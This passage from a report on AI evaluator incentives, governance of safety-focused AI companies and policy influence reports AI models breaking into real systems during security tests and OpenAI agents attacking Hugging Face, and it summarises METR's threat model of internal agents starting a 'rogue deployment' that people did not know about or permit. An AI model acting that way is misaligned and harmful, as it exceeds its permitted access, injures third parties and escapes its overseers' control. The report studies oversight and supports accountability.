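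The Gujarat system for auditing pollution would be hard to copy for AI evaluation. A checker in Gujarat could repeat a reading at the same outlet with the same equipment and compare it with a legal limit. No such limit exists for scheming, and two good teams could honestly disagree about what a model's behaviour means. A government can't easily pay auditors for accuracy when nobody knows the right answer. Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. More than 30 audit firms worked in the trial each year, whereas only a few companies test frontier models, and they specialise in different dangers.

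The customers' motives also differ. Gujarat's factories bought audits because the law required them, so many wanted the cheapest audit that would pass them. AI developers began buying evaluations before any law required it, and some of their staff want to learn about faults before the public does. Gujarat is therefore only a loose comparison for today's market, though it would be a closer one if laws made evaluations compulsory. Its factories also had good reason to act on an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the trial.

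The unannounced repeat checks look easiest to adapt. If a second team repeated a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and reliably recognised softened results, each softened result would have a 20 per cent chance of being exposed, twice the level at which honesty became the better business decision in the example above. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available and give the second team access to it.

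### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Borrowers who sell bonds usually pay for their own ratings, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely than pollution readings do, in that they require more judgement and come from a few agencies that rate many large repeat customers.

Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of credit ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of loans or bonds. The team that monitored the ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings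 differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Neither study was a randomised trial, so differences in skill or method could explain part of the gaps. But both agree with the Gujarat findings, even though the agencies had long-established reputations to protect. Researchers could eventually make a similar comparison in AI, because Apollo charges developers for evaluations and METR, a non-profit, doesn't. So far, though, the two have tested few of the same models and used different methods, so a comparison would mean little.

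Over the years some borrowers default and most don't, so researchers can also check which credit rating agency was too generous. AI evaluations lack this test. An evaluator that underestimates the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe may appear accurate until the catastrophe happens.

Reforms of these markets were modest. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required upfront payment for credit ratings. US laws restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies could sell to companies they judged. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, argued that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but legislators didn't adopt the idea. When Duflo and colleagues published their trial in 2013, they knew of no reform in any market that had fundamentally changed outside auditors'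 incentives.

### Apollo charges developers, under its own rules

Apollo Research defended charging developers in the conflict-of-interest policy it published in November 2025, arguing that evaluators deserve fair payment, at least until the field finds a better arrangement. Evidence from Gujarat gives some support to Apollo's demand for a market-rate fee, since auditors there often charged too little to cover the work. Apollo also refuses payment that depends on the result, much as Cuomo's agreement required rating agencies to be paid in advance.

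Apollo bars any employee with a financial interest in a developer from working on that developer's evaluation. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its research. These rules work well against conflicts such as an engineer owning OpenAI shares or a client offering a bonus for a clean report. They do much less to address Apollo's interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer, because everyone at the company shares that interest and they can't all recuse themselves.

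The policy also predates Apollo's outside investors and its monitoring product, Watcher. Apollo relies on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to run Watcher, so a dispute with either company could be expensive. The policy's ban on separate grants and investments from developers doesn't cover this reliance.

The public also has to trust Apollo to apply the rules, and Apollo has published only some of their details. If it disclosed what share of its income came from each developer and which contracts had ended, outsiders could at least see how much it stood to lose from a harsh report. Developers might object because the figures would reveal something about their spending.

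### METR refuses developers' fees

METR tests frontier models and reviews developers' own risk assessments, but its *Featured Research* says it does not accept payment for this work. Donations cover most of its costs. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, and it names many of its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR does accept substantial free use of developers' models, which saves it money.

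One case suggests that METR is able to criticize AI developers harshly. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). The reviewers thought that a survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

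Anthropic kept working with METR anyway. In July it was discussing another independent review, and METR now lists an assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. This is the opposite of what happened to the imaginary evaluator. But it is only one case, and dropping a well-known critic would have looked bad because Anthropic had publicly called for outside evaluation.

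METR still needs access that only developers can give. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information. METR looked at whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to stop.

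The four companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. Companies could also remove or anonymise such information, and METR noted this only when its staff thought the missing material was highly relevant.

METR gave up developers' fees but still had to consider what developers might refuse to show it. Its staff acknowledged that their need for good relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and how hard they resisted redactions. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim because they thought it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. They stand by their conclusions, but if a company had withdrawn, readers might have seen a report on three developers without learning that there had been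 a fourth.

Donors can influence an evaluator too. Many people who fund research on AI risk already believe the risk is serious, so an evaluator that kept finding little danger might struggle to raise money. That could bias it towards alarming results, while a company paid by developers may lean towards reassuring ones.

Donors may also own shares in the industry. METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also supports METR, and Eric Schmidt has invested in Goodfire, which works for OpenAI as an evaluator. As METR summarises it, its ban on donations from frontier developers' employees doesn't cover people who only invest in those developers. There is no evidence that either donor has influenced a finding,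 and METR has enough supporters that losing one would hurt it less than losing a customer would hurt a hypothetical evaluator paid by developers.

Donations may also be a poor way to fund a whole industry's audits. If the law required several developers to undergo deep assessments every year, charities would be paying for a service to some of the richest companies in the world.

### AVERI writes standards and audits nobody

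Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years before leaving in 2024. In January 2026 he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI doesn't plan to carry out audits itself. Brundage expects accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do that. AVERI therefore doesn't need to please developers to win audit contracts.

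Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like the work developers buy now. Level 4 would be rigorous enough for governments to rely on in an international agreement. If evaluators stated the level of their work, readers would know how much they had been able to examine, and a developer couldn't pass off a few days of black-box testing as a full audit.

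The levels don't determine who chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage thinks insurers, large customers and investors may demand audits even if no law does. Demand from insurers could reduce the conflict of interest, because an insurer that will have to pay for a model's failures wants to know about its faults. An insurer that hired the auditor itself would resemble the investors who paid for one of the ratings in Strobl and Xia's comparison. But it would still care most about losses it had agreed to cover, and no insurer could cover the worst outcomes that safety researchers fear.

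AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, out of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, specialises in AI insurance and writes its own standards, so it would gain if businesses came to expect audits against them. AVERI also took money from current and former employees below executive level at frontier developers. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

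That may well be true of people who give money to an organisation that wants outside auditors to examine their employer. But employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and METR refuses donations from current employees. AVERI's defence is that it does not judge individual companies. However, a weak standard would affect every audit that followed it, so AVERI's independence from developers matters too.

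| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Whom the evaluator still needs to satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's contracts | The developer | The developer, at a market rate | Developers, for renewal and access |
| METR's assessments | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors, with free model use from developers | Developers, for access; donors, for money |
| AVERI's proposed audits | Not settled | Not settled; insurers and customers might create the demand | Whoever hires the auditor |
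| The Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The researchers who checked accuracy |

A public body could charge developers a compulsory fee, hire evaluators with the pooled money, and guarantee those evaluators access. This would bring AI closer to the Gujarat system. The public body would then have much of the power over evaluators that developers have now, and evaluators might learn to please officials instead. A government that wanted its own country's developers to win might prefer reassuring reports. Publishing the evaluators' methods and repeating some of their tests would help under any of these arrangements.

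### Who answered for the Irregular incidents?

Evaluators also make mistakes, and someone has to tell the public when they do. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached the open internet during security tests that Irregular helped run, and broke into real systems. Irregular had not isolated the test environments as intended. These break-ins were separate from the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but that attack led Anthropic to look through its own records.

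Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its staff began the search on 23 July and found all three break-ins by the next day. They notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and published an account on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and for up to three months neither Anthropic nor the company it had hired to run careful tests had noticed. The two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed either.

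OpenAI disclosed its own case on 4 August. Meta confirmed another within days and said it had learned of the problem from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. When reporters then asked Irregular whether other customers had had the same problem, the company said its investigation was continuing and it couldn't go into further details, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

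Another customer, Google, did not disclose its case until September. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular says it told all four developers in late July. If so, it already knew about Google when it declined to answer in August. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, as testing companies usually owe their customers. But its silence let each customer decide when the public would learn about a failure in Irregular's own work.

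Anthropic and Meta also described their responsibility differently. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, listed checks that it and Irregular could have made, and said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a generous way to handle a supplier's mistake, but it doesn't settle who was legally liable. Meta attributed its incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular.

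In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, and said the company had solved the problem on the day it came to light. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* noted that he had still disclosed few technical details. His 11,000-word blog post in August was mostly about the future of AI security.

Irregular doesn't seem to have lost its largest customers. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with it, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which cites CNBC. The company had only about 35 employees and very few direct competitors, so developers may find a specialist tester harder to replace than the $6 million example assumes. A developer might still react differently to a tester that embarrassed it with an accurate report.

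Anthropic chose METR for the independent review it was discussing in July. It offered to give METR all the test transcripts and let it run the models involved. METR takes no fee from Anthropic but uses Anthropic's models for free.

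## Do governance rules keep a company to its purpose as it grows?

METR can publish a harsh review of a developer, but the developer's directors and shareholders decide what to do about it. Many founders of safety-focused companies therefore adopt governance rules, hoping to prevent mission drift, an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose. Anthropic is the only safety-focused company that has become very large, so it provides most of the evidence on whether such rules work.

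### The duty to balance interests

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the people the company affects and its stated purpose as well as shareholders' interests. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Only shareholders can sue over this duty, and they usually need to hold at least 2 per cent of the company's shares. Once the shares trade on a stock exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough, even if it is less than 2 per cent. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. At that price, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so a small fund or a long-serving employee could now bring a case.

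Shareholders who sue directors for neglecting the company's public purpose would find it hard to win. A court accepts the directors' decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it and chose something a sensible person might have chosen. In the Arizona State Law Journal (2026), Weiss cites critics of OpenAI's restructuring who called the directors' duty to consider that purpose "toothless in practice" and knew of no reported attempt to enforce a company's public purpose in Delaware. Shareholders who think the directors care too little about profit can sue under the same right. Holders of a majority of the shares can also vote to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

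Weiss thinks founders can achieve more by granting specific powers, which they can do in an ordinary company. A charter could let a chosen shareholder veto the release of any model that had not passed certain tests. Since 2024 Delaware law has also expressly allowed companies to grant such vetoes by contract. The holder could block a release without having to persuade a judge that the directors weighed things badly. Other shareholders might still sue over the harm to their investment, and no court has yet ruled on such a safety veto.

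### Founders' votes

Founders with voting control can turn down investors' demands, as Conjecture's founders could, but nobody can make them use their votes for safety. Anthropic's seven co-founders kept this control when the company went public. Their jointly owned company, Founder LLC, holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of the seven can decide. Because the seven own about 10 per cent of Anthropic in nearly equal parts, those four could outvote everyone else while owning less than 6 per cent of the company.

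The founders also have a lot to gain from growth. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts their combined stake at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that they have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charity. The remaining fifth would still be worth about $4 billion to each of them. One advantage of sharing the votes, rather than giving a single founder control, is that Dario Amodei needs three colleagues to agree with him.

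### Apollo's mission directors

Apollo Research's mission directors have far less power than Anthropic's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a mission director, holds one of three board seats, so his vote decides the outcome only when the other two directors disagree. If the board grows to six, two mission directors would need one more vote for a tie and two more for a majority. Apollo allows them to put the mission first, but its announcement did not specify who appoints them, who can remove them or whether they can veto anything. The company said it was still working on further safeguards.

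A director who always loses the vote still reads the board's papers and can object before a decision is final. He can also resign and explain why. Apollo's managers would have reason to take that possibility seriously with Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and then criticised it publicly. But he would have to give up his seat to do it.

### Anthropic's trust

In 2023 Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, though Anthropic picked the first group. They hold a special class of share that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by people who helped design it, describes how the trust would fill one of the five board seats at first, then two, then three, as time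 passed or the company reached fundraising targets.

Under this springing arrangement, founders keep control while the company is small, and outsiders gain it when there is more money and possibly more danger. Anonymous critics had suggested a similar arrangement for Conjecture a few months earlier.

A governance change triggered by a fundraising threshold can be avoided. The investors whose money would trigger it negotiate with the founders just before it happens, and they can ask for a new clause as a condition of investing. Founders who dislike the change can also raise slightly less. A fixed date is harder to avoid, so it was sensible of Anthropic to use both, though shareholders could still agree to change the charter before that date.

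Anthropic also included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, and that outsiders had no evidence it could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic disclosed much more in the prospectus for its share sale. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* sets out five classes of share:

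| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Almost nothing |

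The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who could. Public investors and business partners can't easily stop it. However, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees get their votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity, which may favour people who care about the mission. The trust is therefore a much better defence against impatient investors than against founders and staff who have changed their minds together.

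When most of the founders have left, their special share and the employees' votes will disappear, leaving the trust with the most power in the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups, each serving a three-year term, which will slow any hostile takeover. This is a second springing arrangement, but its timing depends on when the founders choose to leave.

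Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board, the company counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

The people in these roles matter as well as their voting power. The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. thezvi thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Narasimhan knows how regulators handle dangerous products, which is useful, but neither man made his career in AI research. There is no publicly known case of the trustees overruling Anthropic's managers. They may have agreed with every important decision, or had too little power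 or knowledge to object.

### Weiss's two tests

Weiss asks whether governments should encourage or require structures like these, or step in when a company abandons one. In April 2025, a group that included three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's restructuring. Weiss's two tests are whether a structure leads to safer decisions than the company would otherwise make, at ordinary start-ups as well as famous ones, and whether its benefits to society outweigh its costs.

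He doubts the first test mainly because outside directors still have to bargain with people the company can't do without. Suppose a product would do society 5 units of harm without a safety feature and 5 units of good with it, but the feature makes the product less profitable. The company's only investor threatens to cut off its money unless it releases the product now, without the feature. A public-spirited director would let the company close, and society would lose the 5 units of good. If the product would instead do 5 units of good without the feature and 15 with it, the same director would release it without the feature, since 5 is better than nothing. Society would lose 10 units even though the director was sincere.

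In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's charity, which formally controlled the business, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft offered to hire him, almost all the employees threatened to quit, and some investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Five days later the board brought him back, and three of the four directors who had wanted him out lost their seats. Anthropic's trustees could also face a threat to quit from staff, many of whom became rich on paper when the company went public.

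Weiss's example depends on the investor's threat being believable, but closing the company would cost the investor money too. If the director had made clear from the start that the product would never ship without the feature, the investor might have done better to pay for the feature. Weiss accepts that directors who refuse all risk could resist such pressure, but thinks they would block too many useful products. A narrower promise, made before anyone is under pressure, might avoid that problem. Anthropic's pledge to pause was a promise of this kind.

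He also doubts that outsiders would always make better decisions. Anyone could see the danger of an AI system that controlled nuclear missiles, but judging whether it might escape control would take deep technical knowledge, and founders usually have more of that than outsiders. Software that picks songs is easy to understand, but its effects on culture are subtle, so a director with a background in public policy could contribute more. The risks that safety-focused companies worry about most, such as scheming, seem closer to the missile example, which makes technical skill especially important on a body like Anthropic's trust.

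OpenAI once also capped investors' profits, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, with any excess going to the charity. Weiss shows how such a cap can backfire. Suppose two people each own half of a company they expect to sell for $100 million, and a safety feature is equally likely to raise the price to $120 million or lower it to $90 million. An owner without a cap would gain $2.5 million on average from the feature. An owner who can't receive more than $50 million would get either $50 million or $45 million, an average loss of $2.5 million, and so has a reason to oppose the feature. A cap of $500 million would have no effect because neither owner could reach it. OpenAI appears to have dropped its caps in October 2025.

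On the second test, Weiss expects investors to pay less for shares in a company that outsiders control, and engineers to prefer employers that don't limit what their shares can earn. Famous founders can overcome these disadvantages. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round, in 2021, when the median for that stage was $11 million. An ordinary start-up might lose investors to a competitor with simpler terms.

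He concludes that these structures are "very fragile" rather than defective, since they help only under fairly rare conditions. Regulators should ask whose money, skills or computing power the company most needs, and not treat the structure as proof of good behaviour or its removal as proof of bad behaviour.

His argument about outside pressure is more convincing than his argument about costs, because OpenAI's board had nearly every formal power and still lost. He doesn't estimate how much more these companies pay for capital, and Apollo found more willing investors than it needed despite its mission seats, though a safeguard that mild may cost almost nothing. He also counts slower AI development as a loss to society. Someone who thinks the most advanced systems could be catastrophic would count part of that delay as a gain, and could reject his conclusion while accepting everything he writes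 about start-up finance.

### How Anthropic grew

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and started the company in 2021, reportedly because they disagreed with OpenAI's balance between safety and profit. By spring 2022, Anthropic had about 40 employees and had raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried.

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had begun to release Claude, it said, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some people in AI safety understood this as a promise never to advance the state of the art. They objected in March 2024, when Anthropic announced that its largest Claude 3 model beat its competitors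 on most common tests. The essay had described a cautious attitude but set no definite rule that they could hold the company to.

Dario Amodei has argued that safety and sales go together. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can understand and control, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster (summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Anthropic's growth fits this argument, but much of it came from Claude Code, which customers may buy mainly because it writes good code.

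Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, about half of it in the third quarter, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the end of the first day the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it had promised but not yet issued (The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026)).

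The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, reports that Anthropic also owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. Most of this is under contracts it can't cancel, so it would owe the money even if it stopped training new models. Spread evenly over ten years, the total is $45 billion a year, more than the company earned from January to September 2026. Nearly half is due to Google and Amazon, and their lack of votes doesn't reduce the influence these contracts give them.

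Anthropic could afford to pause for several months. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sales in November added more than $100 billion. It would lose customers and momentum but would not go bankrupt, so it has a freedom to put safety first that few start-ups have had.

### The end of the pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of AI capability and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place before its models reached the next level. The policy was voluntary, and Anthropic could rewrite it.

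Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new version adds industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals and regular, externally reviewed risk reports, but drops the earlier pledge to pause. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would not pause under the new terms if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

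Anthropic said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that it had hoped for. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic (2026) also presented the revision as a way to be more open and accountable, after two years of learning what the policy did well and badly.

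Critics thought Anthropic had given up the promise that distinguished it from its rivals. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, called the policy core to the company's safety effort because it meant Anthropic would stop building systems it couldn't control (AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*). In 2023, ControlAI exaggerated what the policy let Anthropic do if a rival might overtake it, but its claim is much closer to the 2026 version.

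Anthropic's main reason, that a lone pause would let competitors set the pace, also seems to have applied from the start, since OpenAI and Google were already competing with it in September 2023. By 2026, Anthropic had seen that its example did not produce a binding agreement. But it also had far more to lose by pausing, so the timing fits both the company's explanation and its critics'.

The promised outside review has had some effect, as METR's criticism of the February risk report showed. Such a review informs the public, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything, which the old pledge could have done.

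### Evidence on the other side

Anthropic did pause some work in 2026 without the pledge. At the end of August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real systems, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks. That must have set it back while it was competing hard for customers. Still, the pause was partial and followed a public embarrassment, so a developer without a safety mission might have done the same.

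Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, called for evaluators embedded in AI developers, agreement among companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators on its own. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down alone and will take the other two steps only if the whole industry does.

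This position is consistent with the reason Anthropic gave in February. If a pause is valuable only when other developers join it, it makes sense to give up pausing alone and campaign for a joint pause. The company has funded that campaign through donations to Public First Action. But a call for everyone to slow down commits Anthropic to little until others accept, and critics who think the company seeks regulatory capture would expect a leading developer to favor a rule that preserved its lead.

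The prospectus supports both readings too. Anthropic told investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities and could lower the value of their shares. Lawyers advise companies to list every conceivable risk in such documents, so the warning is weak evidence of what managers intend. thezvi thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also understands its core plan to be "closing the loop", in which AI systems would increasingly do the work of improving AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. That plan is hard to reconcile with the company's caution in 2022, although the founders might reply that rivals will do it anyway.

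### What one case can show

Anthropic's founders have kept control of their safety-focused company while it has grown to be worth more than a trillion dollars. But founder control doesn't guarantee that a company will keep a particular pledge, because the founders can change their own minds. No outsider is known to have forced the February revision on Anthropic's founders.

The case can't show whether the trust or PBC status made Anthropic safer, because nobody can observe the same company without them. Weiss declines to generalise even from OpenAI and Anthropic together, since two companies are too few to separate the effects of a structure from those of everything else about a firm. Anthropic's safeguards have also had unusually favourable conditions, because its founders have stayed together and had investors competing to fund them.

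Smaller companies face different pressures. Apollo doesn't need hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, and Weiss expects safeguards to work better in companies that depend less on outside capital and computing. But founders of ordinary start-ups can't dictate terms to investors as Anthropic's could, and a testing company can lose its access to a model at short notice. Such a company is more likely to take on profitable work that has little to do with catastrophic risk than to join a race to build powerful AI. Safe Superintelligence's reported plan to release a model, despite its founding promise, suggests that a company can change course even without customers.

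Drift is also harder to see at a small company. Outsiders can debate Anthropic's changes because it publishes its policies. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in its changelog between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months. A small evaluator may drift just by taking different customers, and no document records that. If Apollo published each year how much of its staff time went to frontier risks and how much to ordinary monitoring, outsiders could follow the change.

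### Drift or a justified change of mind?

A company can give the same public explanation whether it has honestly changed its mind or drifted from its purpose, so the direction of many small changes is better evidence than the explanation alone. Researchers could record whether each change across all nine versions of Anthropic's policy made the company's duties stricter or looser, preferably without knowing which version came first. If nearly every important change eased constraints on the business, drift would be the likelier explanation. If Anthropic had often tightened its duties even when this made business harder, the February decision would look more like a judgement about one mistaken promise.

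Internal records might show whether anyone had argued against unilateral pauses in 2023, before pausing became so expensive, and whether a model was close to triggering the pledge when managers decided to drop it. The trustees are well placed to ask for them. They could also publish their own view of the revision, including any disagreement among themselves, for readers to compare with the company's account.

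A company can also make its new position testable by saying in advance what would change its mind again. Anthropic says, in effect, that it would pause if its rivals did or if it had a large enough lead. It could define that lead and let an outside body judge when it had one. It could also sign a contract to pause that took effect only once the other large developers signed. The contract would not bind Anthropic while the others refused, and if they all signed, Anthropic could no longer say that it was acting alone.

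## How is influence measured, and what has the policy work achieved?

Anyone can compare Anthropic's new scaling policy with the old one and see what changed. It is much harder to tell how a small company or campaign group has changed a law, because many people may have asked for similar things and officials rarely say whose advice they took.

Claims of influence also refer to five very different levels of achievement. The first is activity, which is what an organisation does itself, such as publishing a memo. It has access when officials or legislators meet it or invite it to testify. Its wording is adopted when someone with authority puts it into a bill, law or official guidance. A rule is enforced when companies have to follow it and someone checks. The last level is reduced risk, meaning that a disaster has become less likely. An organisation can reach one level and get no further. For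 example, the sponsors of SB 1047 got their wording through both houses in California, but the governor vetoed the bill.

### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists who use process tracing follow a decision from the first proposal to the final text. They check who suggested what and when, and look for evidence that would be surprising if a group had had no influence, such as an odd phrase that appears in the group's draft and later in the law. The work is slow, so a researcher can cover only a few decisions. It can also miss influence exerted through phone calls, which leave no record, and a researcher who studies one group closely may overestimate its influence.

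Another method, called preference attainment, compares what each group asked for with the outcome. Researchers can apply it to hundreds of decisions, but it counts luck as influence. Suppose a scale for audit rules runs from 0 (no audits) to 100 (strict yearly audits), and the final law is at 50. A group that wanted 55 and did nothing would score much higher than a group that wanted 100 and persuaded legislators to move from 20 to 50.

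Researchers can also ask the people involved in a policy who influenced it. Kevin Wei and his co-authors did something similar when they interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in AI policy. Participants know things that no document contains, but they have reasons to slant their answers. A lobbyist may exaggerate her role to impress donors or play it down to avoid accusations of capture, and officials may understate lobbyists' influence because they like to think they decided on the merits.

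The methods have different weaknesses, so a claim is more believable if two or three of them agree. None of them easily detects influence that keeps legislators from discussing a subject.

### Money and results in Washington

The best-known attempt to measure lobbying across many issues is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors. They randomly sampled 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed people on different sides, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. About 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and failed campaigns.

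Those who already had the policy they wanted had the biggest advantage, because legislators have little time, any change has opponents, and a bill can fail at many stages. When policy did change, it tended to change a lot.

Money may still matter. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, so the two sides often had similar resources, and their effects could cancel out. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy groups won earlier. Baumgartner and his co-authors warned that people without money often had no lobbyists, so their problems rarely became issues that anyone could study. The research also predates super PACs.

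Leading the Future's experience fits these results fairly well. The super PAC demanded that state AI laws be blocked without an equivalent federal standard, which would be a large change to existing policy. Hashim and Irwin judged in October 2026 that this demand had become untenable because voters overwhelmingly wanted regulation. An aide to Ron Conway, one of the original donors, said that Conway regretted giving. This is somewhat encouraging for small safety groups, but those that want new laws also have to overcome the advantage that existing policy has.

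### ControlAI's campaign in numbers

ControlAI is seeking an international ban on superintelligence with a method its managers borrowed from business. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare it to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many potential customers reach each step towards a purchase. ControlAI's staff contact a lawmaker, give a briefing, ask for a signature on a statement, then ask for a public declaration and finally for action in parliament. Miotti and his colleagues say the steps are so clearly defined that a new graduate can be told to make a number go up.

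By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026). *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the most detailed British figures. Starting with no contacts in December 2024, about three staff held more than 160 meetings and won 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, 93 from the Westminster parliament and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Miotti has since put the total at more than 130.

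About 48.5 per cent of the previously uncommitted British lawmakers who received a briefing went on to sign. This is a high rate, but lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who ignore the email. The rate also leaves out lawmakers who signed without a briefing, and there seem to be many of them. If 160 meetings were each with a different unconvinced lawmaker, they would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from other sources. ControlAI's supporters sent over 10,000 emails to British politicians, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures.

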